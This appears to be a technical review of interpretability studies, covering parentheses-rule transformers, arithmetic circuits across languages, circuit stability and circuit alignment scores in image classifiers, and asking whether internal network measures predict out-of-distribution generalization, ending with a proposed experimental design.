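Real networks may need many more exceptions to learn a better rule, since the networks Shah and colleagues trained memorized the exceptions instead. Ahuja and colleagues had 100,000 training examples for questions and added 10,000 that only the intended rule could explain. In a network trained without the added examples, they found one group of attention heads that followed the intended rule and another that followed the first-auxiliary rule, even though the network's overall behaviour was closer to one of the two. When they trained with the added examples, they could no longer find a group that followed the first-auxiliary rule.

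Developers can also change which rule is shorter. Ahuja and colleagues did so by requiring the network to predict whole sentences, and using more varied sentences can have the same effect. Another way is to build known regularities into the network's design so that it doesn't have to learn them. Marty and colleagues suggest that earlier training on varied data similarly makes complex but reliable rules easier to learn.

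All of these methods require information about the intended rule beyond what the original training data contain. Someone has to know that polar bears exist and count as bears before adding them to the training set. Examples that rule out one known rival rule can still leave others that nobody has thought of, so developers also need a way to find out which rule a network has learned before it receives inputs on which the rules give different answers.

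## Do internal measures predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

Examining a network's internal structure while it handles familiar inputs may show which rule it has learned. Several recent studies test whether this works, but most measure reuse or the consistency of a mechanism (similar circuits for different kinds of input), and few measure simplicity. Evidence about one property doesn't carry over to the others, because a network can, for example, apply a complicated mechanism consistently.

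### Parentheses that fit two rules

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 parentheses. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, at every position, the closing parentheses so far don't outnumber the opening ones. Each training string satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "((()". The out-of-distribution strings, such as "())(", satisfied only the counting rule, so a network that counts accepts them and one that checks nesting rejects them.

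The researchers trained 15 networks with each combination of depth (one, two or three layers), attention heads per layer (two or four) and weight decay (none, weak or stronger), varying the starting weights and data order. All 270 got at least 99% of new strings from the same source as the training data right. Differences in accuracy on familiar inputs therefore can't explain much of what the networks did with the OOD strings.

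The answers to the OOD strings formed three clusters.

| Rule followed on OOD strings | Share of these strings rejected | Networks that fit the rule closely |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0% | 66, nearly all with one layer |
| Nesting | 90% or more | 28, all with two or three layers |
| Accept if the first symbol is "(" | About 55% | 18, all with one layer and no weight decay |

The other 158 networks were less exact, and only three of the 270 rejected every OOD string.

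The 18 networks in the third cluster, which nobody expected, must follow one rule on familiar strings and another on unfamiliar ones. The first-symbol rule gets half of the rejected training strings wrong, so a network that used it on familiar strings could not have reached 99% accuracy. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Many of the one-layer networks that ended up counting also seem to have used the first-symbol rule earlier in training. Every one-layer network trained with weight decay ended up counting, which fits the idea that weight decay removes such leftovers.

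Weight decay made the counting rule more common in networks with one or three layers, but the nesting rule more common in networks with two. Counting is shorter to state in words, because nesting includes it and adds a condition. If weight decay favoured the shorter rule, it would have favoured counting at every depth. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the training settings.

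### Reading the rule from attention

To predict the rule, the researchers looked at where each head attends when the network reaches the end of a string. They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated the positions that violate the nesting condition from those that don't on at least 80% of the familiar strings containing both kinds. No one-layer network had such a head. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the OOD strings. Only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had a hierarchical head.

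A fairer test uses networks that the predictor was not fitted on. Each score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | New networks, known training settings | New networks, unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
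| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When results from similar networks are known, the training settings predict a network's rule better than its internals do. The internals become useful when the settings are new. Even then, general statistics, such as the largest attention weight, predict the rule as well as the interpretable head does, so the prediction doesn't depend on understanding the mechanism.

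Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 79 larger transformers that turn statements into questions, the task on which Ahuja and colleagues compared the first-auxiliary rule with the rule based on sentence structure. The pattern used for prediction was a head that attends to the main verb's auxiliary, which occurred in 59 networks. The reported precision (0.76) and recall (0.85) imply that about 45 of these 59 followed the structural rule, out of about 53 such networks in total. Guessing "structural" for all 79 would be right 67% of the time and would give the same combined score (F1) of 0.80. On held-out networks, the head scored 0.76 on the scale in the table, so it has some predictive value, but much less than the F1 score suggests.

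### Heads that work against the rule they predict

A pattern can predict a rule without helping to carry it out. To test this in the parentheses networks, the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly. They sorted the networks by the type of hierarchical head each contained. Violation-detecting heads always attend to violations. Sign-matching heads attend to violations if the last position is a violation, and otherwise to the positions without violations.

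Networks with violation-detecting heads rejected fewer OOD strings when their attention patterns were removed, as expected if the heads support nesting. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected more, so their heads seemed to be suppressing nesting, even though they were just as strongly associated with it. Ablating single heads had the same effects, but smaller. In the networks that form questions, ablating the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

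The result depends on sorting the heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings, which makes it less paradoxical than it sounds. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is all a predictor would have, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. So the heads that the prediction was based on did not consistently oppose the rule.

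Flattening all the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6 points, but it often greatly changed the answers to OOD strings. Across networks, the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the lost part on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others. If so, a researcher who leaves a part out of an explanation because ablating it seemed harmless may be omitting the part that matters most on unfamiliar inputs.

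The experiment looked for signs of one known rule and did not measure simplicity or reuse. This method can be used only when someone has already thought of the rules the network might follow.

### The numeric circuit in three languages

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) studies reuse in 13 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. They checked whether the parts of each model that handle "44 + 22" also handle "forty-four plus twenty-two".

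They found the parts with attribution patching. For each problem, they made a second version with the signs flipped, such as "44 − 22", and recorded the model's own answers to both. The preference score is 1 when the model reads the original and 0 when it reads the flipped version. The attribution of a unit is then

(activation on the original − activation on the flipped version) × slope of the preference score,

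where the slope is the rate at which the score changes with the unit's activation. Because the score uses the model's own answers, the method works even when most of them are wrong. The 1% of MLP units with the highest average attribution on problems in digits form the model's numeric circuit.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeric circuit | Correlation of overlap and accuracy across models |
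|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 (p = 0.003) |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 (p = 0.04) |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (p = 0.10) |

The overlaps (Jaccard indices) are small but above the roughly 0.005 expected by chance for sets of this size. English had the most overlap and Italian the least in every model, which matches the order of accuracy.

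The correlations across models are imprecise because they are based on only 13 models. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.92 for English and −0.11 to 0.81 for Italian. The Italian correlation could therefore be zero or as strong as the English one. Most models got so few Italian problems right that there was little variation to predict.

General ability is a likely confounder. A larger or better-trained model might have more overlap and also read number words more accurately, without the overlap causing the accuracy. De Varda and colleagues report no control for model size in this comparison.

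### Why failure is easier to predict than success

Comparing problems within one model avoids this confounder. The researchers added up the attributions of the numeric circuit's units on each word problem. This sum, which they call the problem's loading, estimates how much of the model's preference depends on the circuit. Loading was significantly higher for correctly solved problems in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlations between loading and correctness were 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29, respectively.

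Actual patching confirmed the estimate. The researchers ran each model on the flipped problem and gave the numeric circuit the activations it has on the original. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, the more this restored the original preference, the more likely the model was to have solved the problem. Random sets of units were much less informative. However, problem difficulty might lower both loading and accuracy, because some problems have three terms instead of two or require carrying a digit.

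Accuracy was close to zero when loading was low, and higher but less predictable when loading was high. Suppose a model solves 2% of the problems with low loading and 55% of those with high loading. Predicting failure for the first group would be right 98% of the time, but predicting success for the second would be right only 55% of the time. This asymmetry would be expected if the numeric circuit is necessary but not sufficient, because the model also has to read the number words correctly and write the answer in the right language, and either step can fail while the circuit works properly. Part of the asymmetry is due to how often the models fail. In a typical model, predicting failure for every Italian problem would be right about 93% of the time.

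A developer could instead look at the model's output. The entropy of the next token is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the one model in which de Varda and colleagues compared the predictors, loading and entropy each explained part of the variation in correctness:

| Language | Explained by circuit loading | Explained by entropy |
|---|---|---|
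| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading did at least as well as two classifiers that the researchers had trained to recognize correct answers on problems written in digits. It also provided information that entropy did not in all three languages. But entropy takes much less computation to measure and was the better predictor in two of the three.

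When de Varda and colleagues chose problem sets on which Llama-3.1-8B was 80% accurate in each format, the circuit from any format predicted correctness in every other. A circuit found from numeric problems that the model got wrong barely predicted correctness. These results suggest that the measure picks up a shared mechanism for arithmetic, although the researchers say they don't know what the shared units compute.

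Loading also requires running the model on the problem itself. A user could treat it as a warning that an answer is probably wrong, but a developer can't use it to predict which kinds of problem the model will fail on.

### Circuit stability

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, measures the consistency of a mechanism. For a given subtask, the importance of a connection e in the network is

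c(e) = average loss without e − average loss of the full network.

The list of these values for every connection is called a soft circuit because each connection has a degree of importance instead of being either in or out. To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks the connections by importance in each and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. A network is circuit-stable at level ε if the average correlation between randomly chosen subtasks is above ε for every division of the task under consideration.

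The row network from the earlier examples shows why the choice of subtasks matters. If each subtask contains sums with the same first number, each one uses a different section of the network, and the correlations are low. If each subtask contains sums with the same second number, each one uses all ten sections equally, and the network looks perfectly stable. A researcher who grouped the sums only by second number would miss that the network uses a different section for each first number.

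Sun's first case study covers addition in Gemma-2-2B, with numbers of one to eight digits and a subtask for each of the 64 pairs of lengths. Grouping subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five families. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different family from those with a longer second number. Although the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum, swapping the lengths changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 points in some cases.

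The number of families depends on the threshold, ranging from one at 0.4 to 64 near 1. The causal direction is also uncertain. Ablation may give noisier estimates on subtasks where the model mostly fails, so poor accuracy could produce apparent instability. Sun also measured circuits and accuracy on the same subtasks. To test whether stability predicts performance on longer numbers, one would have to measure stability on, say, sums of up to four digits and then test the model on eight-digit sums.

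In the second case study, prior knowledge of the task was needed to tell whether a difference between circuits was a good or bad sign. The model phi-1.5 evaluated logical expressions with and without parentheses. If the only operator is "not", parentheses make no difference to the answer, so a good model should use the same circuit either way. Phi-1.5 used significantly different ones, and adding parentheses lowered its accuracy by 40%. With "and" or "or" in the expression, parentheses can change the answer, so Sun expects different circuits. The model did use different ones, and its accuracy held up.

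In the third case study, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged whether statements about sport were plausible. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised both accuracy and stability. The subtasks were five random subsets of the same questions, so, as Sun acknowledges, the stability measure reflects how much the soft circuit varies from sample to sample. The new prompt produced both changes, and the experiment does not show that one caused the other.

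Sun connects stability with simplicity by arguing that duplicate mechanisms lengthen a network's description, which raises the theoretical upper limit on its error. However, the case studies do not measure description length, and the limit applies only to inputs from the same source as the training data.

### Comparing circuits across picture styles

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) looked for consistent circuits in image classifiers. They built 48 classifiers, one for each combination of four network architectures, four training methods and three forms of regularization. Their dataset was PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. They trained each classifier on three of these styles and tested it on the fourth.

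Their Circuit Alignment Score compares the circuits that a network uses for each class in two styles. A similarity measure for graphs gives every pair of circuits a value from 0 to 1. The score is

average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes.

Suppose a network's circuits for dogs in photographs and in sketches have a similarity of 0.8, and its circuits for guitars have a similarity of 0.6. The similarity between dog and guitar circuits is 0.3 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. The score is the first average minus the second, 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. It falls if the dog circuit changes more with the style or if the dog and guitar circuits become more alike.

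The table gives the rank correlation between several predictors and accuracy on the held-out domain, for PACS and two larger collections.

| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on held-back images from the training domains | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA (similarity of activations) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| PAC-Bayes complexity | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
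| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Spectral complexity | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.16 |

The last three rows are the closest these studies come to testing simplicity. All three measures reflect the complexity of the weights, and all did worse than ordinary accuracy. But many other measures are possible, so these results don't rule out a better measure of simplicity.

CKA is a weaker baseline here than it appears, because Banerjee and colleagues applied it to numerical summaries of the extracted circuits, whereas researchers normally apply it directly to activations. The more important comparison is with accuracy on the training domains, which can be measured without extracting circuits. On cartoons, a developer who tested the networks in order of Circuit Alignment Score would have found the best one by the fifth attempt, compared with the seventh when ordering them by training-domain accuracy.

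### How the score avoids target data

In the experiment, Banerjee and colleagues calculate the score by comparing circuits across the three training styles, and use the fourth style only to check the prediction. The score therefore needs no pictures in the new style, but it does need labelled pictures from several domains and some extra training on them to extract the circuits. Because of these requirements, the researchers overstate their method when they describe it as prediction from weights alone.

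The method also assumes that the new domain will differ from the old ones roughly as the old ones differ from each other. If a network uses the same dog circuit for photographs, paintings and sketches, it may well use it for cartoons, but this reuse is weaker evidence about X-rays or photographs taken at night. The score also requires more than one training domain to compare.

The accompanying theory covers a somewhat different quantity, the average score between the training source and domains drawn at random from all those the network might meet. Suppose two networks' scores differ by m on average, with a standard deviation of σ across domains. The theory states that the probability of ranking them in the wrong order after sampling M domains is at most

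σ² / (M × m²).

With three domains, the limit is 33% if m equals σ. If m is half of σ, the formula gives 133%, which is uninformative because it exceeds 100%.

Even with unlimited domains, this theorem would only recover the ranking by true average score. To link this ranking to accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume that whenever one network has higher average OOD accuracy than another, its true score is also higher (monotonicity). This is nearly the conclusion they want to reach. They don't prove it, but point to the correlation of 0.88 across their 48 networks. But strict monotonicity would require the two rankings to match exactly. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.88 means that about 15% of pairs are in the wrong order. The small number of domains may explain some of these errors, but nobody can tell from the data whether it explains all of them.

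Banerjee and colleagues offer a proof that a network with perfect accuracy in every domain must have stable and distinct circuits. The proof does not show that a network with stable circuits will be accurate, and it gives no way to rank two imperfect networks. It also treats different ways of computing the same function as equivalent, although they argue against CKA on the grounds that a good measure must distinguish them.

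The significance test is also weak. The researchers used ten random permutations, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/11, or about 0.09. This matters more for the smaller differences between methods, because a correlation of 0.88 across 48 networks is very unlikely to be chance.

### Ordinary accuracy as a rival predictor

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, also use circuits to predict how image classifiers perform on new data, but only in vision transformers. They propose a score called Dependency Depth Bias for choosing a network before deployment. To monitor the network after deployment, they measure the distance between its circuits on familiar and on new inputs, for example by comparing the importance of each connection.

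The supplement to *Inside-Out* reports results for networks trained on one PACS style and tested on another, for all 12 combinations. On average, the rank correlation with OOD accuracy is 0.90 for one version of the circuit score and 0.88 for plain accuracy on the training style. The circuit score had the higher correlation in ten of the 12 combinations, but usually only slightly. Its advantage is larger in a straight-line fit, where it explains 86% of the variation in OOD accuracy on average, compared with 77% for plain accuracy. Its advantage would therefore be greater for estimating a network's OOD accuracy than for picking the best network.

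Plain accuracy predicts so well because the networks differ enormously in general ability. Those that started from random weights averaged 48% on the familiar style and 20% on the others, while those that started from OpenAI's CLIP model averaged 92% and 70%. Almost any sign of competence will separate these two groups. Strong networks are harder to compare. Networks first trained on the large ImageNet-21k collection did better than the CLIP group on the familiar style, at 97%, but slightly worse on the others, at 68%. An internal measure would be most useful if it could get comparisons like this right.

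Any circuit-based score also depends on how well researchers can find the circuits. *Inside-Out* compares several methods for finding circuits by how far the circuits' behaviour departs from the full network's, averaged over circuits of all sizes. On ImageNet, this distance was 0.10 for the best method and 0.59 for the worst, compared with 0.73 for random circuits. Two teams using different methods on the same network could therefore make different predictions.

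*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) argues that high-level warnings of failure in real use are hard to get from circuit-level work. It proposes a "top-down" search for markers in the overall arrangement of a network's activations, modelled on medical biomarkers. The analogy fits the parentheses experiment, because a biomarker can indicate a disease without causing it. A biomarker that works in one population of patients may also fail in another, so by the same analogy researchers would have to validate a network marker on architectures and tasks they had not used to find it.

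### What these studies leave untested

The studies control for different things, and each leaves out something that another includes.

| Study | Property measured | Networks | Equal accuracy on familiar inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Trace of one known rule | 270 and 79 | Yes, at least 99% |
| De Varda and colleagues | Reuse across formats | 13 | No |
| Sun | Consistency across subtasks | One or two per case | Not applicable |
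| Banerjee and colleagues | Consistency across domains | 48 | No |
| Peng and colleagues | Circuit structure and its change | Several settings for each of six starting points | No |

With 13 models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is about 0.71 or higher. Models from the same family also share data and design, so the 13 models are not independent observations.

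The Circuit Alignment Score has a correlation of 0.88 with OOD accuracy, compared with 0.73 for accuracy on familiar inputs. If both figures came from a single ranking, the score's correlation after adjusting for accuracy on familiar inputs would be at least 0.72, however closely the two predictors are related. Accuracy on familiar inputs therefore can't explain away the score's result. The training method is a more plausible common cause, because three of the four methods encourage networks to treat different domains alike, which might raise both the score and OOD accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues report correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 even among networks with the same training method, though each group had only 12 networks.

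None of these experiments varies simplicity while holding accuracy on familiar inputs fixed. Zhang and colleagues varied one kind of simplicity by penalising CLIP's effective degree, but in one of the two versions the penalty also raised accuracy on ImageNet itself.

### A more decisive experiment

A better test could follow the design of the parentheses experiment and add an intervention on simplicity:

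1. Choose several tasks in which two known rules agree on every training input. In half of them, the intended rule should be the shorter one, and in the other half the longer one.
2. Train a few hundred networks with the same architecture, data and number of steps. Assign half of them at random to a treatment that should simplify their internal structure, such as the penalty on irregular activations that Sheppard and colleagues used.
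3. Compare treated and untreated networks whose accuracy and loss on familiar inputs match closely. Accuracy alone is not enough, because two networks that are both 99% accurate can differ tenfold in loss. Report how many networks had no match, since discarding them could bias the comparison.
4. Measure simplicity and reuse on familiar inputs only, with the code, the circuit method and all thresholds fixed in advance. Check that the treatment changed the measures it was supposed to change.
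5. Record a prediction for each network before testing it on inputs where the rules disagree.
6. Score the answers for accuracy and, separately, for coherence.
7. Compare the predictions with cheap alternatives: the training settings, the loss on familiar inputs and the entropy of the outputs.

Both kinds of task in step 1 are necessary because different hypotheses predict the same result when the intended rule is the shorter one.

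| Hypothesis | Intended rule is shorter | Intended rule is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler structure improves generalization | Simpler networks are more accurate | Simpler networks are more accurate |
| Simpler structure only favours the shorter rule | Simpler networks are more accurate | Simpler networks are less accurate |
| Structure is unrelated to the choice of rule | No difference | No difference |

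If the second hypothesis is right, simplicity might still predict coherence in both kinds of task, so the answers need separate scores for accuracy and coherence.

The treatment could affect OOD behaviour for reasons unrelated to simplicity. For instance, it might speed up learning, so that treated networks spend longer in a late phase of training. Testing a second, quite different treatment, such as pruning weights during training, would help rule this out. If both treatments shorten the network's description and shift OOD behaviour in the same direction, simplicity becomes the more likely cause.

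The experiment needs about 85 networks to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and about 194 for a correlation of 0.2. This is feasible with small transformers. Li and colleagues needed about 25 hours on an H100 AI processor for all their parentheses networks, including some recurrent ones.

They have also released all 270 transformers, so a preliminary version would need no new training. Six combinations of depth and weight decay, with 30 networks each, produced both nesting networks and others. A researcher could measure the local learning coefficient or the compressibility of these 180 networks on familiar strings, then check within each combination whether the measure predicts which networks reject the OOD strings. Without a randomized treatment, the result would only be a correlation. But nesting is the longer rule when stated in words, so these networks could still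 help to separate the first two hypotheses in the table.
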